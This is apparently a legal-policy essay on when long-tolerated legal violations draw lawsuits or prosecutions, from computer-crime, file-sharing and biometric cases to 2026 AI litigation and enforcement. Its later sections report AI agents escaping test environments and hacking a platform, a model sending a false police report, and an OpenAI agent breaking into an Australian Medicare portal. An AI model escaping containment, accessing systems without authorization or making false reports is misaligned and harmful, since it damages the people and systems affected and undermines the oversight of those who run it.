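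Prosecutors soon used the act against the kind of conduct Congress had in mind. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant to expose weaknesses in network security. It spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines. A jury convicted him in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to gain access, not that he meant to do damage. The case was an ordinary first use of a new statute, since nobody had been tolerating such programs.

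Commercial websites had published terms of service since the 1990s, and many users violated them, for example by giving a false name or age. Officials tolerated this, and nobody seems to have faced criminal charges for it until 2008.

This changed with the case of Lori Drew, a mother in Missouri. In 2006 she took part in a scheme to befriend a 13-year-old neighbor, Megan Meier, through a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy. The messages turned cruel, and Megan died by suicide. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that Drew had broken. But MySpace kept its servers near Los Angeles, and the US attorney there, Thomas O'Brien, charged her with unauthorized access because the profile broke the site's rule against false registration details, and he helped try the case himself.

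The jury acquitted Drew of the felony versions of the charge but convicted her of misdemeanors. In 2009 the judge threw out those convictions. He reasoned that if every breach of a website's terms were a crime, website owners would decide what was criminal, and users would not have fair notice. Missouri had meanwhile extended its harassment law to cover electronic messages, which addressed what happened to Megan much more directly.

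Prosecutors in Boston relied partly on a similar theory against Aaron Swartz in 2011. JSTOR, the archive whose articles he had downloaded, had already settled with him and did not want to pursue the matter. After Swartz died, members of Congress introduced "Aaron's Law", which would have removed breaches of terms of service from the act, but it never came to a vote.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), after more than two decades of dispute, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a license plate for money. He had a valid login and had broken only his department's policy. The Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information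 that is otherwise available to them" (quoted in Reason, 2021). The majority rejected a broad reading that the Justice Department had pressed in recent years (Mann, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*).

Congress has not rewritten the phrase. The Court left open whether a written rule can put information off limits, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. The Justice Department narrowed its charging policy in 2022, most visibly for security researchers.

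### Napster and YouTube

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy and distribute their music and films. For decades people taped records for their friends anyway. Record companies complained but did not sue the people taping. In 1992 Congress barred suits over noncommercial home taping in return for a royalty on digital recorders and blank media.

Napster launched in June 1999 and let strangers search one another's computers for songs. It had tens of millions of users within two years. Record companies had tolerated private copying, but they never tolerated Napster and sued it six months after it launched. Napster argued that the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 protected its users, but a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the law did not cover copying onto computers. The court noted that up to 87% of the files on the service might be copyrighted. Napster shut down in July 2001.

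Napster's users moved to services that were harder to shut down because they had no central index. Part of Napster's business model had been that the record industry would never bother to sue individuals, according to *Copyright Laws and Cases*, a set of course notes from Loyola University Chicago. But from 2003 the industry's trade group sued more than 30,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset refused, and her case went through three trials. The damages started at $222,000, rose to $1.9 million, and fell to $54,000. An appeals court then restored the original $222,000, or $9,250 for each of 24 songs that cost about $1 apiece.

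Becker's formula helps explain why the campaign did not stop file sharing. If 20 million Americans shared files, and 30,000 of them paid $5,000 each, the average cost over the whole campaign was

(30,000 ÷ 20,000,000) × $5,000 = $7.50

or less than the price of one CD. The trade group announced in December 2008 that it would stop suing individuals and work with Internet providers instead. Several large providers later agreed to send customers a series of warnings, but that system closed in January 2017, mainly because some copyright owners thought it did not discourage repeat infringers.

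YouTube opened to the public in 2005 and attracted much copyrighted material. According to an internal estimate later disclosed in court, 75–80% of streams contained such material, though some of it was there with permission. Google bought the site in 2006 for $1.65 billion. In March 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued for more than $1 billion over some 160,000 clips.

YouTube's best defense was a 1998 law that protects a company from damages for what its users upload. The company keeps this protection only if it removes infringing material when an owner complains and doesn't ignore specific infringements it knows about. A trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010, an appeals court revived part of the case in 2012, and the trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The companies settled in 2014, reportedly without any payment. Napster had invoked the same law, but the trial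 judge thought it did not qualify, and the appeals court left the question for a trial that never took place.

Well-organized copyright owners could sue Napster and YouTube equally easily, so neither popularity nor private lawsuits can explain why only YouTube survived. YouTube stored the videos itself and could take them down, while Napster's files stayed on its users' computers. YouTube also carried a lot of original video and had a parent company that could afford seven years of litigation. Its most important advantage may have been that it could pay owners. From 2007 it built a system that recognizes copyrighted material in uploads and lets the owner block the video or take a share of its advertising revenue. Some owners wanted their clips on the site anyway, and YouTube said Viacom had hired marketing agencies to upload clips secretly.

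Congress did not change the main copyright rules. Copying songs without permission is as illegal as it was in 1999, but most people now listen through licensed streaming services, and copyright owners have turned to other targets, including companies that train AI models.

### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint went bankrupt and it was unclear who would get the prints. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. A private company must explain in writing why it is collecting such data and how long it will keep them, and must get the person's written consent. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

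Hardly anyone sued for seven years. Many employers installed time clocks that scanned workers' fingers, and Facebook began to recognize faces in users' photographs and suggest names for them. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had used finger scans since about 2004 to give employees access to computers and pay records, but did not ask for consent under the act until 2018.

In 2015 lawyers filed class actions against Facebook on behalf of its Illinois users, and suits against other companies followed. Such suits became much more attractive in January 2019, when the state's highest court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent, and the court held that she could sue without showing any further harm. Lawyers were soon filing hundreds of suits a year, many of them over time clocks.

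In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the amount to $650 million after the judge questioned whether that was enough. The class had about 6.9 million members, who could have claimed $6.9 billion at the minimum of $1,000 each, so Facebook paid less than a tenth of that. Most members never filed a claim, and those who did received a little under $400. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face data.

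The sums became stranger in 2023, when the Illinois court ruled 4–3 in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the act each time it scans someone. Take an employee who scans a finger four times a day for 250 working days:

4 × 250 × $1,000 = $1 million a year

White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 employees. The court's majority replied that judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature look at the problem. White Castle eventually settled for $9.4 million.

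The legislature amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now owes that person damages only once, so the employee in the example would get $1,000. Companies still need consent, and people can still sue without showing harm. Federal judges disagreed over whether the amendment also applied to scans made before it passed.

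Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general did so until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same face recognition feature. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois.

### What set off the challenges

| Case | Scale | Visible harm | Organized victim | Private right of action | Ambitious or hostile official |
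|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights over the Causbys' farm | Heavy wartime traffic | Yes | No, one family | Yes, against the government | No |
| PGP | Worldwide | No | Only the government itself | Not under the export law | Possibly; prosecutors never explained |
| Lori Drew | One profile, though millions of users broke such rules | Yes, a child's death | No | Yes, but MySpace did not sue | Yes |
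| Napster | Tens of millions of users | Disputed losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube | Hundreds of millions of viewers | Disputed losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biometric scans in Illinois | Millions of people | Rarely | No, lawyers assembled the classes | Yes | No |

Scale is the most common trigger in these cases. Drew's case is the exception, because she broke the same kind of rule as millions of other people but was charged because of Megan's death. One terrible event can therefore be enough to prompt a prosecution if an official is determined to find a charge. Ambition is the hardest trigger to verify, because a prosecutor who wants attention and one who is appalled by a child's death may bring the same case.

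A private right of action was decisive in most of the other cases, because the Causbys, the record companies and Facebook's users could sue without persuading an official to act. Private plaintiffs also did better than prosecutors. They won money or closed a business in every case except YouTube's, while prosecutors never charged Zimmermann and judges threw out the convictions of Drew and Van Buren. One likely reason is that judges interpret vague laws more cautiously when a defendant could go to prison. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and prosecutors do sometimes win, as they did when a jury convicted Storm.

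The choice of targets matched harm most closely in the Causbys' case, because the Court made harm to the land the test. The harm to Megan Meier was far worse, but it had little to do with access to MySpace's computers, and a prosecutor could have brought the same charge against someone who lied about their weight. In the PGP case, the government feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Robert Morris Sr., a retired National Security Agency official and father of the Robert Morris convicted in 1990, told Zimmermann that the agency had worried the published code would teach many people to write strong encryption. The concern was real, but prosecutors never had to show that PGP had caused such damage, and human rights groups were using it to protect witnesses.

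File sharing probably cost the record industry a lot in total, but the industry sometimes sued the wrong people. Its investigators joined the file-sharing networks and looked for users whose music folders were visible. They could trace an Internet account but not identify the person using it, so the industry sued some parents for what their children had done. Deborah Foster, whose daughter had done the downloading, won $68,000 in legal fees after the industry dropped its suit against her.

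The formula for damages influenced which suits lawyers brought in Illinois. A time clock that scanned thousands of workers every day was worth more to a lawyer than a single careless use of someone's face, even if the clock's data never leaked. One argument for fixed damages is that a person can't replace a stolen fingerprint, so it is better to make companies careful beforehand. That argument justifies paying people who can't prove a loss, but, as the legislature evidently agreed, it doesn't justify charging White Castle separately for each of a thousand scans of one worker's finger.

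### New applications and dormant laws

In most of these cases someone applied a law that was already being enforced to a new kind of conduct. Courts had long used property law against overhanging buildings, the State Department had licensed encryption for years, and prosecutors regularly charged hackers. It was uncertain whether these laws covered airplanes, Internet postings or fake profiles. The Illinois act was different because its text plainly covered finger scans from the day it took effect, but people didn't use it.

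In 1988, Congress passed a federal law on video rentals after a newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The law lets people sue for $2,500 if a company discloses what they watched. People filed a modest number of cases under it in its first decades, but in 2022 lawyers began filing hundreds of suits against websites whose tracking software sent Facebook data on which videos their visitors had seen.

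Whether a law is active or dormant matters to someone deciding if a practice is safe. A person can argue that an active law of uncertain scope doesn't apply to them, as Drew and Van Buren did successfully. But if a dormant law clearly applies, the only argument left may be that nobody has enforced it, which American courts almost never accept. White Castle and other Illinois employers lost on most of the important legal questions and got relief from the legislature. Dormant laws also give less warning. Anyone could see how prosecutors used the computer crime statute, but a restaurant manager installing a time clock in 2012 would have found almost no sign that the biometric act mattered.

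### Practices that nobody challenged

These cases are on record only because someone brought a challenge, so they can't show how likely a challenge is. An illegal practice that goes on for fifty years without a lawsuit leaves no court file, and historians seldom write about it. Suppose five technologies of the past century ended up in court after being widely used in ways that broke some written law. If 50 technologies were used that way, the odds of ending up in court were one in ten, and if 5,000 were, the odds were one in a thousand. The five cases alone can't show which total is right.

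The sampling problem also makes it hard to tell what triggers a case. Nearly all the challenged practices were widespread, but that doesn't establish scale as a cause. Forwarding other people's emails and sharing streaming passwords are also widespread, and hardly anyone has faced a case over either. To measure the effect of scale, researchers would need to know how many of the unchallenged practices were widespread too. They could start with a list of laws passed in a given year, find practices that broke them, and follow those practices for decades. Even then, some would count as unchallenged only because nobody had sued yet, as violations of the Illinois act would have in 2014.

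Comparisons within each story are more informative. Balloonists and bomber crews flew over private land under the same maxim, and the only clear difference was how much they disturbed the people below. Home tapers and Napster's users both copied music without paying, but with Napster the record companies had a single company to sue. The closest comparison is between Illinois and Texas, where the same company ran the same feature under similar laws. Private lawyers in Illinois sued almost seven years before the attorney general of Texas did.

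## Which AI conduct has been challenged, and which has not

With AI, too, private plaintiffs went to court before most officials did. Researchers had trained language models on internet text for years with few objections from copyright owners. Lawsuits multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the practice became a business with millions of customers. This looks like the tripwire effect, although copyright owners had tolerated the practice for only a few years, while landowners tolerated balloons for more than a century.

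Officials have since brought their own cases, mostly about what AI companies tell their customers. They have done much less about AI systems that break into computers, though a person who did the same could go to prison.

| Who acted | Against whom | Under what law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | Anthropic | Copyright | $1.5 billion settlement, final approval in July 2026 |
| Four nonprofits | Five AI companies | California's unfair competition law | Filed in November 2026, no ruling the next day |
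| Private plaintiffs | Four AI companies | Antitrust | Filed in September 2026 |
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI | State law, over alleged misstatements about safety | Request to restrict new models pending in November 2026 |
| Eight states | OpenAI | State law, over alleged harm to users | Filed in October 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Companies that sell or use AI tools | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly settlements |
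| New York City | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Local Law 144 | Very little enforcement |
| European regulators | Companies that build or use AI | AI Act | No fines under the transparency rules by September 7, 2026 |
| Australian authorities | OpenAI | Criminal Code | No charges reported, new offenses under consideration |

### Pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books and scanning purchased books were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. After the ruling, the case was about how Anthropic got the books, which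 was the part it found hardest to defend.

Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books were in two of the pirate libraries. The class came to about 482,000 books, far fewer than seven million, partly because many of the downloads were duplicates and partly because it included only books whose owners had registered them in time. The same rule would have defeated most of the claims against Tehranian's imaginary professor. At the statutory minimum and maximum for each book, Anthropic could have owed anything from

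482,000 × $750 = $361.5 million

to

482,000 × $150,000 = $72.3 billion

The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

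A settlement sets no precedent, and judges disagree about training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since AI-written books could flood the market for books written by people. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them.

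Nobody seems to have charged Anthropic or its staff with a crime, and prosecutors don't appear to have said why. A charge is conceivable under the written law. Willful infringement for commercial advantage becomes a felony if someone makes at least ten copies, worth more than $2,500 in total, within 180 days. Anthropic made many times that number of copies. Prosecutors would have difficulty proving willfulness, because courts generally require proof that the defendant knew the copying was illegal. Anthropic could say that it believed fair use covered the downloads, and prosecutors would have to disprove this beyond a reasonable doubt. In their civil suit, the authors could have won damages without proving anything about the company's state of mind.

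The Justice Department's guidelines also tell prosecutors to consider whether a noncriminal remedy is adequate, and a $1.5 billion payment probably is. Political support for the industry may also have mattered. In July 2025 President Trump said that nobody could expect AI companies to pay for every article or book their models learn from. The limitation period for criminal infringement is five years. It ended in the summer of 2026 for Anthropic's largest batch of downloads, made in June 2021, and ends in July 2027 for a second large batch.

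Aaron Swartz downloaded a similar number of articles and faced felony charges. But prosecutors charged him under fraud and computer crime laws and relied partly on MIT's and JSTOR's attempts to block him, whereas pirate libraries don't try to keep anyone out.

### The suit to stop new models

Copyright law let the authors sue and claim damages for each book. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have no comparable statute. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

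The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It lets plaintiffs sue over violations of another law, even if that law contains no private right of action. In 1998, for example, the state's highest court let a private group sue a grocery chain over cigarette sales to minors, although the ban was a criminal statute. Private plaintiffs can therefore sue when officials don't act. In 2004 voters narrowed the law by limiting private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet that requirement, because the same court ruled in 2023 that an organization may count staff time it had to divert to counter the practice.

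The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites past incidents and the companies' own warnings as evidence. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a chance of about 25% that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry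 might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements are unusually good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, because defendants rarely say in public that their product might kill everyone. They are weaker evidence that the danger is serious enough, and close enough, for a judge to halt an industry's research. The past incidents are easier to prove, but a court could respond to them with a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment. California courts can also turn away unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies may argue that the legislature has already decided how to regulate these models. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't forbid them to build the models, and only the attorney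 general can enforce it. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

State officials have asked for similar orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models share human values. These suits have a better chance than the nonprofits' suit because they are based on injuries to particular people and an attorney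 general usually doesn't have to show a personal loss.

AI companies also face the opposite complaint. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A company that slows down alone runs little antitrust risk, but it may lose customers to competitors.

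### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Deception is usually easier to prove, because the agency can compare an advertisement with the product. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits.

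In September 2024 the agency announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its software performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Three others were against businesses that claimed to use AI to help customers make easy money from online stores.

*Five Weeks, Zero Agent Enforcement* (Nair, 2026), an apparently machine-written article on the news site Forkast, reports that the agency had brought at least 13 actions under this program by September 2026. Nearly all of them were about deceptive marketing, although the article describes them all that way. The exception was the fifth of the original cases, against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from almost no information. Some subscribers used it to generate tens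 of thousands of reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, not of exaggerating what its product could do. Two commissioners dissented because the tool also had honest uses. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside.

An earlier case against Rite Aid went further. The drugstore chain had used face recognition for years to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the FTC called this unfair and got the company to accept a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The agency has punished a company for harm its AI caused people, but the case depended on a human-run business that had deployed the system carelessly and on identifiable victims.

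The FTC has other powers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who treat chatbots as companions, though such an inquiry may not lead to a case. Since May 2026 it can also enforce a federal requirement that online platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI agent that broke the law by itself.

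### New York City's law on hiring tools

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Passing a law is easier than putting it into effect. Colorado, for example, adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then postponed it before any company had to comply. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the few AI laws that researchers have been able to study in operation.

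The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the number. But federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so publishing a low one makes a lawsuit more likely.

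For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

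The city could ask employers directly, but it seldom did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about a hiring tool, and operators failed to route three quarters of the calls to the right department.

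Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of illegal use counts separately, so the total could reach almost $550,000 a year. But an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to publish a number that could help someone sue it.

A requirement like this also suits some tools better than others. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that auditors can test a system built for one task against known results. They can't test a general-purpose chatbot in the same way, because it has no single task and its behavior depends on how people prompt it. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot may use different instructions every day, so last year's audit would be a poor guide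 to this year's decisions.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a much larger law, and its duties take effect in stages.

| Duty | In force since | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue |
| Document general-purpose models, and manage the risks of the most powerful ones | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
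| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Meet safety and quality rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Not yet | €15 million or 3% |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

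Nair found no fines or other enforcement actions under the transparency rules in their first five weeks. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the older bans either. Nair calls the inaction deliberate and structural, and points out that the EU's AI Office has about 125 employees and that 12 member states missed the deadline for appointing authorities. The shortage of staff is an obstacle, but five weeks is too short to show that the inaction is deliberate. French regulators issued the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million against Google, in January 2019, eight months after the law took effect.

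Privacy laws have so far cost at least one AI company more. Clearview AI built a face recognition service from billions of photographs it copied from websites. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Curl and Rozenshtein recount that people in the United States sued Clearview under the Illinois biometric law and other states' privacy laws, and settled for about $50 million. The company didn't have that much cash, so it agreed to give them a 23% stake instead.

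### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website and retrieved data that was not public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The website was a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not tell the responsible agency until September 10, when it wrote to an email address for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

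The damage was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later made a similar statement, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But a person who did the same thing on purpose could well face charges.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors could charge only OpenAI or people who work for it. The most obvious offense is unauthorized access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison under Australia's Criminal Code. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant caused the access, intended it and knew it was unauthorized. Intent could be hard to prove when a model acts on its own, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the law firm Sparke Helmore about four similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic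 reported in July. Whoever gave the agent its task presumably wanted statistics and did not know about the break-in until much later. Robert Morris, by comparison, intended his program to get into other people's computers.

Under the Criminal Code, a court can treat a company as having intended an offense if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated such conduct, or if it failed to maintain a culture of compliance. Prosecutors could argue that a company that runs agents without the usual safeguards fits this description. But they would first have to show that an employee, agent or officer carried out the act, and "agent" in that rule almost certainly means a person or company, not software. If everything OpenAI did took place abroad, prosecutors would also need the attorney general's consent. The long delay in telling the government may have been legal too, since Australia's main duty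 to report data breaches covers personal information.

Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. In September, officials were considering a law enforcement response, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on November 10 a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

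The government chose to change the law. It accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that don't report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent," which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

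Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in management knew about the bribe, but a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If the same approach applied to AI, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what someone at OpenAI intended, which they can hardly do. Courts would instead look at which precautions the company took, though they would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable for a technology that its developers can't fully predict. The new crime would presumably not apply to what happened in June.

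If OpenAI committed no offense, the Medicare breach shows a gap in the written law rather than in its enforcement, because there was no violation for officials to overlook. The same may be true of the false report to the Philadelphia police, since false reporting is normally a crime only if the person making the report knows it is false.

Prosecutors have less trouble finding a defendant when a person directs the AI. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls, and prosecutors charged him under existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, but the Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million.

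### Whether general law is enough

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues against responses like Australia's. He thinks people greet each new technology with wonder, then fear it, and then demand a law against it, as they did with the printing press and comic books. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and they often guess wrong. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, which small competitors have the most trouble obeying. He cites a Mississippi age-verification law for social media that led the small platform Bluesky to leave the state. Agencies then struggle to update their rules because rulemaking has become slow, and officials may enforce the rules selectively. He argues that general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts already cover most of the harm that AI can do, and that judges can adapt them case by case.

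He would allow new laws, but wants them to be rare, modest and general. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is one of his cautionary examples.

Several AI cases support him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued under discrimination laws, some dating from the 1960s, alleging that Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. The suit has probably put more pressure on makers of hiring software than Local Law 144 has. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI under ordinary product liability law after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

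But judges can adapt the law only to disputes that reach them, and somebody has to pay to bring a dispute to court. Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs could find lawyers because copyright law offered at least $750 for each of several hundred thousand books. A person who loses $40 to a misleading chatbot can't hire a lawyer, and may not be able to join a class action either, because many companies' terms of service require customers to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration. Applicants can't sue over a score they never learn about. And a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it is of little use if the harm is as large as the nonprofits in San Francisco fear.

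Dickinson could answer that legislatures should make lawsuits cheaper for everyone instead of writing rules for AI. That might help with small losses, though the Illinois biometric cases show that lawyers then pursue the claims with the highest damages. It would not help with the Medicare portal, because the general criminal law requires a guilty mind, and perhaps nobody had one.

New statutes also leave open the question of who will enforce them. New York City wrote a rule for hiring tools but relied on complaints to enforce it, and almost nobody was in a position to complain. Wang and Barocas suggest a middle course, that regulators focus on particular uses of AI and their effects and rarely base rules on technical features such as a model's size. For example, an agency that already supervises lenders could examine how they use AI without needing a general AI law.

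General laws also go unenforced. Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and in most, practicing without a license is a crime. Chatbots now answer detailed legal questions from huge numbers of people, which is arguably practicing law. The FTC objected to DoNotPay's advertising, not to its lack of a license, and no state appears to have prosecuted a major AI company over legal advice. Many people who can't afford a lawyer benefit from that tolerance. But the statutes remain in force, and a state official who wanted to put pressure on an AI company could use them.

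## What happens when AI detects violations or obeys the law itself

Officials overlook many violations because finding and proving them takes time, and AI could save them much of it. Software can already spot some violations for a few cents each. AI agents are also taking over tasks from people, and developers could prevent violations by building agents that refuse illegal tasks. Either approach, taken far enough, leads to perfect enforcement, in which officials detect and punish every violation or technology makes violations impossible. No legal system is close to that, but partial versions exist for traffic, privacy and copyright.

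### Fines that assume most violators escape

Legislatures set many penalties on the assumption that police will catch few violators. The economists' formula divides the harm by the chance of being caught, so the fine for a $10 harm should be $1,000 if police catch one violator in 100. If cameras then catch every violation and the fine stays the same, violators pay a hundred times the harm they cause. Someone who commits the violation once every working day, 250 days a year, would owe $250,000 a year instead of $2,000 or $3,000.

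Penalties this far above the harm also deter violations that do more good than harm. A plumber who double-parks for ten minutes to stop a flood may cost other drivers $10 and save a customer $500. An average penalty of $10 wouldn't deter the plumber, but a guaranteed fine of $1,000 would.

The obvious remedy is to cut the fine to $10, and some evidence suggests that small fines work when detection is reliable. Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* describes research on cameras that record every passing car. Getting a ticket reduced drivers' later speeding by about a third, and drivers who had paid €35 were as likely to comply afterwards as those who had paid €70. Neither amount is large, so the study can't show that a €5 fine would work as well.

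But the government that collects the fine may prefer not to lower it. Even where the money goes to private plaintiffs, the law can be slow to change. Illinois legislators took about eighteen months after the White Castle ruling to stop damages from growing with every finger scan.
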